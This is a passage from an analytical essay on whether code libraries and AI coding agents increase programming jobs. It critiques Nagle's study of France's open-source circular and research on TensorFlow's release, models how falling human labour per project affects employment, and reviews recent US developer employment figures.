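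Some open-source activity comes from people looking for jobs. *Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) followed some 22,900 GitHub developers who moved to a new place, about a third of whom also changed jobs. In the months before the move, the job changers were about 12% more active on open-source projects than people who moved for other reasons. They favoured programming languages that pay well, and other users copied and bookmarked their projects less than usual. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck estimate that job changes account for 4.9% of all open-source activity. Part of the effect came from first-time contributors, which matters for the French study because it uses their number to predict employment.

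### France tells its ministries to favour free software

In September 2012 Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault signed Circulaire 5608, guidelines that told government departments to favour open-source software when they bought or overhauled their systems. He wanted to save money, and job creation was not a stated aim. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, treated the circular as a natural experiment, comparing France with 20 other countries that belonged to both the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He measured open-source activity by counting public contributions on GitHub from January 2009 to September 2016 by the roughly half of people who gave a location in their profile.

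Nagle's main method is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the country with the new policy and subtracts the change in the other countries, which stands in for what would have happened anyway. These are the average monthly contributions implied by his simplest version, which has no control variables:

| | Before | After | Increase | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 20,500 | 164,700 | 144,200 | 8.0 |
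| Average comparison country | 6,000 | 52,900 | 46,900 | 8.9 |
| Italy | 5,000 | 51,400 | 46,400 | 10.3 |

The French increase was about 97,000 contributions a month larger than the average increase elsewhere, and that difference is the estimated effect of the circular. When Nagle controls for population, income, education, internet access and other differences between countries, the estimate falls to between 50,000 and 57,000 a month.

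The multiples in the last column are a reason for doubt. GitHub contributions rose almost ninefold in the average comparison country and only eightfold in France. France gained more in absolute terms largely because it started with more than three times as many. Controlling for a country's size reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the controls don't account for larger countries gaining more when contributions are growing several times over everywhere.

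Nagle's second method handles this better by comparing France with a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble France before the circular. Until September 2012, the two averaged almost the same number of contributions a month, at 20,656 and 20,659. Afterwards the real France was ahead in most months, and the gap widened. This is decent evidence that something raised French contributions, but it could have been another French event of the time rather than the circular.

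Nagle used Italy to test whether a wider trend had led governments to pass such laws and programmers to contribute more. Italy passed a very similar law in August 2012, but officials largely ignored it. If a wider trend were responsible, he reasoned, contributions should have risen there too. When he repeated the analysis with Italy in place of France, he found no measurable effect.

This placebo test is weaker than it looks. Italy began with about as many contributions as the average comparison country, so a comparison of absolute increases would show no effect in Italy even if the French result came entirely from France's larger size. Italian contributions grew tenfold, faster than French ones. Nagle applied the placebo test and the synthetic France only to contributions, not to his results for start-ups and jobs.

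### From 883 contributors to 42,000 jobs

Nagle reports that the circular raised the number of IT start-ups founded in France by 9% to 18% a year and the number of people in IT jobs by 6.6% to 14% a year. The jobs figure comes from multiplying two estimates. His most cautious estimate is that, because of the circular, 883 more people a year made their first contribution on GitHub. He then estimates that each new contributor leads to between 48 and 102 more people in IT jobs:

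- 883 × 48 = 42,384 jobs
- 883 × 102 = 90,066 jobs

France had 642,000 IT workers in 2012, so these are increases of 6.6% and 14%.

Nagle concedes that 48 to 102 jobs per contributor "may seem very high". He argues that GitHub is only one of the places where people contribute, so the 883 contributors counted there represent many others elsewhere. He also says that start-ups and companies that adopt open source need IT staff, most of whom never contribute to it.

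The multiplier of 48 more likely reflects IT workers becoming contributors than contributors creating IT jobs. IT workers are the people most likely to contribute, so countries with more of them naturally have more contributors. The average country in Nagle's data had about 309,000 IT workers and 1,910 new contributors a year, or 162 IT workers for every new contributor. The multiplier is also close to the 52 that Nagle gets from a plain regression across all the countries, which he says should not be interpreted causally.

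The figure of 102 comes from a method designed to isolate the effect of the circular. Nagle first predicts the number of new contributors from the circular and the control variables, then relates the prediction to employment. But France is the only country with the policy, so anything else that affected French IT employment after 2012 can also affect the result. Causation could also run the other way, since Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck's results suggest that some people make a first contribution because they are looking for work.

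Nagle's results for start-ups and companies also leave most of the jobs unexplained. He estimates that the circular led to 23 to 42 extra IT start-ups a year. He mentions WhatsApp, which had 55 employees when Facebook bought it. If all 42 start-ups had hired that many people, they would have created 2,310 jobs, about 5% of his lower estimate of 42,384. He also calculates that between 1,645 and 14,807 more French firms used open source. Even with the higher number, each firm would have had to hire nearly three extra IT workers to reach 42,384 jobs. His direct comparison of France with the other countries showed no increase in the share of workplaces using open source; the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

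The extra code also seems too little to account for the jobs. Nagle estimates that writing the extra French contributions would take at least 215 developers working full time. That estimate is low because he assumes one line of code per contribution, but it is far below 42,000 people.

The start-up result has a similar weakness. Nagle's direct comparison finds 51 more start-ups a year in France than expected. With the same set of control variables, he finds 2,955 more new contributors a year. At his upper rate of one start-up for every 21 contributors, France should have gained about 140 start-ups, almost three times as many as it did. So the relationship between contributors and start-ups across Europe didn't hold for France, the country he applies it to. The more cautious range of 23 to 42 may still be about right, but he gets it by combining that relationship with a much lower estimate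 of the number of contributors. (Against the 229 IT start-ups founded in France in 2012, 23 more is a 10% increase, not 9%.)

Nagle relates the number of people in IT jobs in a given year to the number of new contributors in that year, so "a year" here means that employment in each year after the circular was 6.6% to 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. It does not mean that the circular added another 6.6% to 14% every year, which would have raised employment by 29% to 69% after four years.

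### What happened to French IT employment

French IT employment did rise sharply after 2012. López Cobo, Rohman and colleagues (2020), in *ICT specialists in employment*, collected figures from the labour force surveys of EU countries and estimated the missing ones. Adding up Nagle's 20 comparison countries gives this picture:

| Year | France | Change | Comparison countries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
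| 2012 | 642,000 | – | 5.65 million | – |
| 2013 | 838,600 | +30.6% | 5.75 million | +1.8% |
| 2014 | 836,800 | −0.2% | 5.97 million | +3.8% |
| 2015 | 950,100 | +13.5% | 6.09 million | +2.1% |
| 2016 | 1,003,800 | +5.7% | 6.43 million | +5.6% |

The French figures support Nagle less than they first appear to, because more than half of the rise in IT employment between 2012 and 2016 came in a single year. His direct comparison of French IT employment with employment elsewhere shows about 160,000 extra jobs, a 25% increase, which suggests that his headline range, which doesn't use this result, is too cautious. But the number of IT workers grew by 196,600 in 2013, more than four times his lower estimate, and then not at all in 2014. For a circular on government purchasing to explain this, companies would have had to hire nearly 200,000 people within about a year of it and then abruptly stop.

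A change in how France counted its workers is a more plausible explanation. France overhauled its labour force survey in 2013, the year of the jump. A *Country Report* on France from January 2014 put the number of ICT jobs in 2012 at 888,000, 246,000 more than the figure Nagle used. The report may have used a broader definition, but a difference in counting can evidently be larger than the whole effect Nagle estimated. If the true number for 2012 was closer to 888,000, there was no hiring boom in 2013.

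The figures for other countries also show large jumps. Portugal's, which are used for comparison, rose 31% in 2014. There is also a break in the data before the circular, because the classification of occupations changed in 2011, according to the Czech Statistical Office's *ICT Specialists in EU Countries*. López Cobo and colleagues warn that figures from before and after that change aren't comparable, and Nagle's data, which start in 2009, include both.

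Starting the comparison in 2013 avoids the suspicious jump. French IT employment grew by 20% over the next three years, compared with 12% in the comparison countries. At their rate, France would have had about 66,000 fewer IT workers in 2016. That difference is within Nagle's range, so the circular may have had a real effect. But France's lead is also within the ordinary variation between countries, since Estonia, Portugal and Slovakia, all in the comparison group, grew faster than France. Starting in 2013 also misses any jobs the circular created in its first year.

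The European definition of an ICT specialist includes graphic designers, people who sell IT products, and technicians who install and repair electronic equipment, so even a reliable increase in ICT specialists would not show that the number of programmers had grown. A ministry that replaced its office software with a free alternative, for example, might need more support staff but no more programmers.

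(Nagle now has an affiliation with the Linux Foundation. A grant from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, paid for part of the study.)

### Google gives away TensorFlow

TensorFlow is a library for building and training neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. Google developed it for its own use and surprised many people in the field by making it open source in November 2015. Other employers hadn't planned for the release, so several economists have used it as a natural experiment. It also bears more directly on the argument from libraries than the French circular does, because it concerns a single library.

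Menaguale (2025), in *Stellar Skills*, searched the text of American job postings for mentions of the TensorFlow library. The number of postings that asked for it rose steeply after its release. The rise remained when she excluded Google or the whole IT sector, and within a few years employers in every broad industry were asking for the skill.

Menaguale also looked at demand for a related skill, the use of Google Cloud, the service through which Google rents out its computers. TensorFlow runs on any company's computers, but it ran especially efficiently on Google Cloud because Google had built special chips for this kind of work. After the release, job postings that asked for Google Cloud skills grew faster, while those for the rival services of Amazon and Microsoft slowed down. Developers who knew TensorFlow were about twice as likely as others to use Google Cloud at work.

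But Menaguale reports that the extra pay for Google Cloud skills fell by 84%, from $24,005 a year to $3,869. She compared jobs in the same industry and occupation, using the 366,547 postings for which she had salaries. We would expect this fall if free code made the skill easier to learn and the number of people who had it grew faster than employers' demand for them.

The 84% overstates the change at the time of the release. Menaguale's equation fits one trend in the premium before the release and another after it. Her two dollar figures are the values of those trend lines in January 2012, almost four years before Google released the library. If she measures time in years, as the size of her other estimates suggests, the premium had fallen to about $8,600 just before the release. It then dropped by roughly a quarter, to about $6,300, and climbed back to about $8,900 by the end of 2019. The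 release may have lowered the premium for a while, but most of the decline came earlier.

Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, studied how the same event affected employers. He used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many people at each publicly traded company had AI skills, and found that workers added these skills to their profiles much faster after the release. Companies that already employed people with these skills became more valuable. Using one of his methods, he estimated the gain at about $14 billion for firms with staff skilled in deep learning, the use of large neural networks.

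Rock found no matching rise in productivity at the time. He therefore thinks that investors were looking ahead. A bank with years of well-organised transaction data could do more with it once people who knew how to train neural networks were easier to find, so the data became more valuable before anyone had used it. He suggests that one of the main benefits Google could expect was lower pay for AI skills in future. (Menaguale cites a further study of the release by Impink, from 2024, which also treats it as an outside shock to the cost of AI.)

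Both studies suggest that a library can complement labour, since employers wanted people who could use TensorFlow and would have had little use for the library without them. But Rock measures the value of companies rather than the number of people they employed, and the gains he finds went to shareholders.

### Why a posting for a skill may not be a new job

An insurer that wants to detect fraudulent claims might advertise in early 2015 for someone who knows Theano or Caffe, two older libraries for neural networks. If the person it hires leaves in 2017, it might advertise for a replacement who knows TensorFlow. The insurer's count of TensorFlow postings would rise from zero to one, but it would still employ one person to do the same work.

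Some of the rise was inevitable. Hardly anyone outside Google could use TensorFlow before November 2015, so the count started close to zero and any successful library would have produced a steep curve. The figures for cloud skills have a similar problem, because part of Menaguale's evidence is Google's share of all postings that list cloud skills, which can rise only if its rivals' combined share falls.

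Relabelling can't explain all of the growth. According to figures Rock cites, job postings related to any kind of machine learning grew from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total between 2013 and 2020. Employers evidently wanted more of this work, and free libraries probably helped them get it. But the research breakthroughs that made neural networks useful, and the cheap computing needed to train them, came in the same years. A company may also have hired a machine-learning engineer instead of a statistician, or paid for the hire by cancelling another software project.

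Menaguale doesn't claim that the release created jobs overall. Her economic model has a fixed number of workers who all work the same hours, whatever happens to wages. When training in one technology becomes cheaper, more people choose it and the pay for it falls, but total employment cannot change. This assumption doesn't undermine her study of which skills people learn, but it means her results are consistent with open source only moving people from one kind of programming to another.

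Testing whether TensorFlow's release added jobs would require comparing the change in total technical staff at firms well placed to use it with the change at similar firms that were not. Rock's LinkedIn data cover employment as well as skills, so someone could attempt this. Faster growth at the well-placed firms still might not mean more jobs overall, because hiring an engineer away from a competitor does not increase total employment.

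### Jobs gained in one place and lost in another

The same difficulty affects the French study on a larger scale. When a French ministry stopped paying for commercial software, the company that lost the sale was often American. Nagle notes that reducing the country's reliance on American software was an unstated aim of the circular. The policy could therefore have created work for French consultants who installed and adapted free systems, while an American vendor cut back. A comparison among European countries would count the French gain but not the American loss.

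French taxpayers might be happy with that exchange, and it would be a reasonable argument for the policy. It would be much weaker evidence that libraries create programming jobs, because their total number may not have grown.

Interest in such policies has grown since 2012. *Open Source Software Production* (Gortmaker, 2025) includes an empirical study of how growing government involvement may affect open-source production. More production would not show whether jobs increased either, because hiring depends on the elasticities of demand and substitution, which the French and TensorFlow studies do not estimate.

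These studies don't isolate the effect of package registries such as npm either. The French circular applied to open-source software in general, from operating systems to office programs, and a department could follow it without installing a package. TensorFlow is available as a package, but it became available to everyone on the same day, whether or not their programming language had a good registry. Measuring a registry's effect would require comparing two otherwise similar groups of programmers who had the same free code, where only one group could install it and its dependencies with a single command.

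So far, there is fairly good evidence that open source changes what programmers learn and which tools employers ask for. But the evidence that it increases the number of people employed comes mainly from one country, where much of the measured increase occurred in the year statisticians changed the survey.

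## How does generative AI differ from a library?

Even if libraries created programming jobs, AI will do the same only if it resembles a library in the ways that affect employment. Some differences weaken the analogy because demand for software would have to grow faster than it did before, though that growth would still create work for programmers. The analogy would fail if a difference allowed demand to grow enormously without creating any work for them.

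### An agent also does the connecting

A library does a fixed task, and somebody has to write the code that calls it. After a hotel's developer installs a date picker, for example, she still has most of her work to do. She has to put the calendar on the booking page, link it to the list of free rooms, find out why guests in another time zone see the wrong day, and test the result.

A coding agent can do this work too. If someone at the hotel asks it to let guests pick their dates on a calendar, it can choose a package, install it, write the connecting code, run the tests and fix whatever fails. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, earlier tools automated single activities, whereas agents join requirements, planning, coding and testing in a loop where the result of one step determines the next. People increasingly set the goals and limits and take responsibility for the outcome.

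Libraries can save only a limited amount of labour. Suppose they supply 60% of a program, and fitting them in takes 19% as much work as writing that code would, as Hewlett-Packard measured for its own components. About 51% of the original labour remains, most of it spent on the 40% of the program that no library contains because it is particular to this hotel. Better libraries can't remove that work unless they cover more of the program. An AI agent can also write the hotel's own code, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

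Agents still fail at a lot of programming. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. Inference software is unusually demanding, much more so than a booking page. Whether the difference between AI and a library breaks the analogy depends on how much work the agent leaves for people.

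### Paying for code by use

Ordinary open-source libraries are free, but AI output is generated for each request, and the customer usually pays for the amount of computing it takes. Money that a company saves on programming can therefore go to an AI supplier instead of to another programmer.

These bills are growing. GitLab said, in the announcement that Willison treated with caution, that developer platforms used to cost tens of dollars per user per month, now cost hundreds and are heading for thousands. A bill of $500 a month would add about 4.5% to the average American developer's 2022 pay of $132,930, and one of $5,000 a month would add 45%. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Six days of spending at that rate would exceed that 2022 salary.

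But the fee also gives programmers some protection, because an employer gains nothing by replacing a person with an agent that costs more. Custom code can also need more human attention than a popular package, because no other companies use it and report its bugs.

Usage fees therefore weaken the analogy with libraries, but it still holds. Although demand for software has to be more elastic to make up for the fees, new projects that need programmers would still employ them.

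### When hardly any human labour is left

Write h for the human labour that goes into each unit of software, with today's amount set at 1, and Y for the amount of software produced. The number of programming jobs is then:

L = Y × h

The earlier formula applies here with h, the human labour per project, in place of 1/A. Suppose 100 programmers complete 100 projects a year, so h is 1. If h falls to a half, employers need 200 projects a year to keep all the programmers busy, and if it falls to a twentieth, they need 2,000. If h falls to zero, employers need no programmers, however many projects they take on.

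This differs from the earlier result, that jobs keep growing with productivity whenever the price elasticity of demand is above 1, because the earlier result depends on programmers' pay being the only cost and the elasticity never changing. Under those assumptions, the price falls towards zero along with h, and demand grows without limit. In practice, buyers eventually run out of uses, as in Bessen's model, and the cost of AI keeps the price above zero.

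The effect of the second limit is easy to calculate. In this table the elasticity is always 1.5, and the last column adds a fee for AI equal to a tenth of what each project used to cost:

| Human labour left (h) | Output needed to keep the same jobs | Jobs if AI is free | Jobs if AI costs a tenth of the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 times | +41% | +8% |
| 1/5 | 5 times | +124% | +22% |
| 1/20 | 20 times | +347% | −14% |
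| 1/100 | 100 times | +900% | −73% |

With the fee, jobs increase until h falls to a fifth, then decline towards zero. Output cannot rise above about 32 times its original level, because software that needs no human labour still costs a tenth of the old price. The fee of a tenth is invented, but any fixed fee eventually has the same effect, and a lower one only delays the decline.

In September 2025, in a passage that *Programming Deflation* preserves, Kent Beck asked whether his two opposing effects could both be right. They can, because in this formula substitution lowers h while the Jevons effect raises Y. In the table's last column, the Jevons effect outweighs substitution at first, and substitution outweighs it later, although buyers respond to price in the same way throughout. Jobs grow by 22% as h falls to a fifth, and the employment figures up to that point give no warning that jobs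 are about to fall.

### The case that people will still be needed

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the doctoral student Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed argument that h will stay well above zero. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding includes choosing the hotel's rule for shortened stays. Executing means designing and writing the code for that rule. Delivering means checking that the page charges the right amount, putting it online, maintaining it and answering for it when it goes wrong. Programmers move back and forth between these layers and need to understand both the code and the business to do any of them well.

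Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged. They think this layer began shrinking decades before AI, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising their essay, includes code libraries among the tools responsible. In this account, AI resembles a library because both shrink the same layer.

How far h could fall then depends on that layer's share of the work. Both essays draw on a 2019 study of about 6,000 developers at Microsoft. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they spent 15% of their day writing or reading code, 14% debugging, 8% running tests on small parts of a program and 2% writing documentation. If AI did all of this for free and the rest of the day stayed the same, h would fall to 0.61, and output would have to rise by only 64% to preserve every job. Other studies put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. Even at 61%, removing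 it all would leave h at 0.39, far above a twentieth.

These figures probably understate how far h could fall. The Microsoft developers also spent 15% of their time in meetings, 10% on email and 5% helping colleagues. Someone who uses agents to build a program that once took a team of six has fewer colleagues to meet, email and help, so agents could also save time outside coding.

But the outer layers may be growing. Fortune (2026) describes a slide Narayanan showed at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, in which a hamburger's patty shrinks to a sliver while its buns grow. If programmers spend more time deciding and checking because AI produces so much code, h falls by less than the time saved on coding. Beck made a similar point in October 2026, when he introduced *Trust Is the Binding Constraint* by saying that teams "accumulate code faster than they accumulate trust".

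Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better models will remove the outer layers. They argue that once AI can make a particular decision, every company can use it to do so, and the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, which never run out because software keeps getting more complex. In a comment on the essay, a software developer gives the example of his company's product search. Colleagues complain that it has "degraded", though it works exactly as it always did, because they now expect a search engine to understand what they mean. Meeting that expectation takes much more work than building the old search did.

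This is a good reason to expect that people will always have decisions to make, but it doesn't show how many people will make them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, who supervises while the machine does the heavy lifting. Every crane needs an operator, but one operator can move what would otherwise take a crowd. Similarly, people could control every software project even if h were a twentieth.

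Their argument about delivery has a similar gap. They say today's AI is too unreliable for a company to release important software that nobody has fully tested and understood. That could change as models improve. They add that even if the technical obstacles disappear, society can choose to keep people accountable through law, policy and shared norms. But a law requiring a qualified person to approve each release might create only a few hours of work per program, depending on what the approval involves.

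Google's experience is often cited as evidence that people remain essential. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research and says that humans remain involved even as parts of the work are automated. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

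The 88% is a share of changes, but h depends on hours. If all the changes used to take equal time and people still spend as long as before on those 88%, h is 0.88, and output would have to rise 14% to keep the same number of programmers. If people now spend a tenth as long on each of them, h is 0.088, and output would have to be more than eleven times as large.

Checking may still take many of those hours. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in August that developers at Anthropic used AI to write more than 80% of their code but had to check it line by line, because the AI too often invented something that didn't work. People also still chose which part of the code the AI should improve. More recently, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google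 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article describes AI as assisting the lab's scientists, so it isn't evidence that they have become unnecessary. But Kavukcuoglu's account does make the October finding of no significant acceleration a weak basis for predicting the next few years.

The agent's ability to do the connecting, testing and repair breaks the analogy only if h gets close to zero. Evidence from 2026 suggests h was still well above zero in professional work, though nobody seems to have measured it directly.

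### Customers who don't need a programmer

Whenever libraries made a new project affordable, a programmer still had to build it, so some of the extra demand for software automatically became demand for programmers. A hotel manager who can't program has no use for npm, but can give instructions directly to a coding agent.

This is the central point of *Jevons Inversion* by davidsj, whom Schmidt identifies as David Jayatillake. He expects demand for software to explode, as the Jevons paradox implies, but thinks many customers will make their own. He argues that anyone competent with Excel already understands data and logical conditions. Such people can't write Python, but they can describe what they want to an AI, check whether the result works and try again until it does.

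Much of this software would run only once. Jayatillake imagines someone who needs to check some data against a set of rules. They could spend two hours doing it by hand, or ask the engineers and wait weeks. Instead, an agent writes a program for it in seven minutes, and afterwards they forget about it. Such a program can also avoid much of the expense of commercial software. It has one user and runs on that person's laptop, so nobody has to sell it, write a manual for it or make it work for thousands of customers.

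Jayatillake thinks the people most at risk are application developers who build similar programs at company after company. He believes compilers, databases and security-critical systems would still need specialists, but that there are fewer of these jobs than there are software engineers today. Over Christmas 2025, he had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, convert the database DuckDB to another programming language. It converted the code, but most of the tests still failed. He concluded that an agent was some way from building a database without highly skilled engineers, though the experiment is now almost a year old.

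Jayatillake's seven-minute program takes little work from programmers, because its user would probably have done the job by hand. Programmers lose work when customers build software they would otherwise have paid a programmer to build. If 40 out of 100 programmers build simple applications and customers take over all of that work, demand for the work of the other 60 has to rise by two-thirds to employ everyone. Jayatillake's argument depends on the share of work that customers take over, but he doesn't estimate it.

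Narayanan and Kapoor write of this possibility, "Maybe. But we'll bet against it." They distinguish vibe coding, in which the user tells an agent what to build and doesn't review the code, from agentic engineering, in which a professional supervises the agent and is responsible for the result. They don't believe companies can produce dependable software by hiring vibe coders instead of engineers.

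Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between coding agents and open-source developers. Only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' saved changes. Vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of human work. Because the developers volunteered to be logged, Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw strong conclusions from the data. The vulnerabilities would also matter much less in a program that runs once on a private laptop than in a booking page that takes card details.

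Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that Fortran, COBOL and the database language SQL all raised hopes that ordinary people would write their own programs, and say "It never happened." That overstates it, since spreadsheets let office workers take over some of COBOL programmers' work. Programming jobs grew anyway, because customers took over only some of the work while demand for the rest increased. That is encouraging for programmers, but an AI agent might let its user build a complete booking system, which a spreadsheet user could never have done.

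This difference could weaken the analogy most while demand for software is booming. If customers build everything they want themselves, programmers gain nothing, however strongly demand responds to price. If customers take over only simple programs, the analogy still holds for the rest, and some amateur projects will eventually need a professional to secure or extend them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the disagreement may be semantic, since people will spend more time getting computers to do new things, whatever their job titles. They leave open whether today's software engineers will fill the new roles, which matters to someone deciding whether to train as a programmer.

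### Months instead of decades

More than 40 years passed between McIlroy's proposal for a components catalogue and the launch of npm, so employers and programmers had plenty of time to adjust to code reuse.

AI has advanced much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects of many kinds at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

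Progress on software has been similarly steep. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete programming tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, 180 times as long as Opus 3's.

The pace matters because buyers need time to find new uses for software. If h falls by half over 20 years, output has to grow by 3.5% a year to keep the same number of programmers. If it falls by half over two years, output has to grow by 41% a year. American software output grew by about 9.5% a year from 2003 to 2022, which is more than the first rate but less than a quarter of the second. A sharp fall in price would make demand grow faster, but the hotel would still have to think of a project, budget for it and persuade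 its staff to use the result.

However, a benchmark score can rise much faster than h falls. In a freelance project, the client has already decided what to order, so the agent skips much of the deciding that Narayanan and Kapoor think will keep people employed. Companies also take time to reorganise their work around a new tool, which gives demand more time to catch up.

Speed alone weakens the analogy but doesn't invalidate it. If h settles at a fifth and buyers take ten years to find enough new uses, the profession could shrink at first but end up larger than it is now. A programmer who loses a job in the second year might leave the profession before it recovers.

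## What has happened to software jobs since AI began writing code?

The United States has more software developers than it did when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but payroll records show a sharp fall in the number in their early twenties. Sources differ on how fast the total has grown, and economists disagree about how much of the fall among young developers is due to AI.

### How many developers there are

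Bessen reports a record 2.5 million US developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. This monthly figure must come from the household survey, because the official employer survey of occupations is annual. The household survey covers about 60,000 homes, few of which contain a developer, so its count of developers can fluctuate from month to month. That count averaged 2,077,000 in 2024, roughly the same as Bessen's 2022 starting figure. If these figures are accurate, nearly all the growth came after 2024.

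Official figures based mainly on employers' reports show slower growth:

| Count | Period | Developers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessen's monthly figures | November 2022 to February 2026 | about 2.1 to 2.5 million | over 5% |
| Employer survey | May 2022 to May 2025 | 1.53 to 1.69 million | 3.2% |
| Official projections (including testers) | 2024 to 2025 | 1.896 to 1.905 million | 0.5% |

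The last row compares the starting points of two successive official forecasts, so data revisions may account for some of the change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected 15% more of these jobs by 2034. In August 2026 it cut its forecast to 10% by 2035, which would leave about 93,000 fewer jobs in 2035 than it had previously expected for 2034. That is still fast growth, since the projection is 10.2% for developers alone and 3.5% for all occupations, according to Wagedex, a website that compiles official job figures.

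Other counts conflict. ADP Research, part of the largest American payroll company, found that the country employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, whereas the household survey shows a large increase over roughly the same years. Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. But that comparison starts in 2021, so it includes the last year of the pandemic hiring boom, before ChatGPT existed.

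Figures for whole industries are more recent but less precise. According to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), the information industry employed 2.74 million people in November 2026, 109,000 fewer than a year earlier and about as many as in 2015. It includes software publishers and search engines, but also film studios, broadcasters and phone companies. Professional and business services, a much larger category that also includes many technology jobs, gained 197,000 jobs over the same year. Wolf Street adds that many information workers moved to workplaces counted in other industries, where they still do similar work. Hiring was also weak across the economy. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

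### Faster productivity growth, slower hiring

Bessen finds that output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year before that. He considers three years of data only suggestive, but notes that they fit case studies in which AI made developers 30% to 50% or more productive. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025 while jobs grew, so he finds it hard to see why another 50% increase would reduce them.

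Productivity growth can speed up because output grows faster or because employment grows more slowly. Software output grew by 9.5% a year up to 2022 and by 9.3% a year over the whole period to 2025, so it must have grown by only about 8% a year in the last three years. Combining that with Bessen's productivity figures gives the growth in the number of developers:

| Growth per year | 2003–2022 | 2022–2025 |
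|---|---|---|
| Software output | 9.5% | about 8% |
| Output per developer | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Developers | 5.4% | about 2% |

Rounding in the published rates could move the 8% up or down by most of a percentage point, but it would still be true that productivity growth sped up because hiring slowed. Growth of 2% a year is also well below what Bessen's monthly counts suggest, which is another reason to think February's record was partly noise.

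### Hiring slowed before the tools arrived

The slowdown in hiring started too early for AI to be the only cause. Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that software job postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. Raymond and Dillon find that monthly hiring of people who build, test and run software rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of that workforce in 2021, then began to fall in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. The business version of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, came out ten months later. Among companies that had not bought Copilot by mid-2025, monthly hiring of all workers fell from 2.7% to 1.8% of staff between January 2022 and December 2024.

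Postings have since recovered somewhat. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (October 2026) reported a 15% rise in US software job postings, led by senior and AI-related roles. CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) showed 57,386 postings for software developers and engineers in May, 2,052 more than in April.

Job postings don't always lead to hires, and AI may have made them a less reliable measure of hiring, because employers who can write an advertisement in seconds may post jobs they are less serious about filling. The title of Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026) describes this mismatch between postings and hires. The Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) reports that new graduates have had particular trouble finding work, especially in software development.

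### The fall among young developers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on young workers. It uses monthly ADP payroll records for January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, with software developers in the most exposed group.

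Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown like the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

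This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, and base pay changed little. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it.

The 19% covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, and measures a shortfall compared with other young workers rather than a drop in the number of jobs. For young developers alone, the number of jobs fell by about 20%, according to a Tech Times UK report citing the AI Index 2026, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. A dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated in October 2026 shows large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest.

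The total number of developer jobs can easily grow while the number held by the youngest developers shrinks. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of all jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If their share of developer jobs was similar, a 1.6% rise in employment among older developers would offset a 20% fall among the younger ones.

### Interest rates, taxes and over-hiring

Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version of the payroll study appeared in August 2025. The main rival explanations include higher interest rates, a change in tax rules and a correction after over-hiring in the pandemic.

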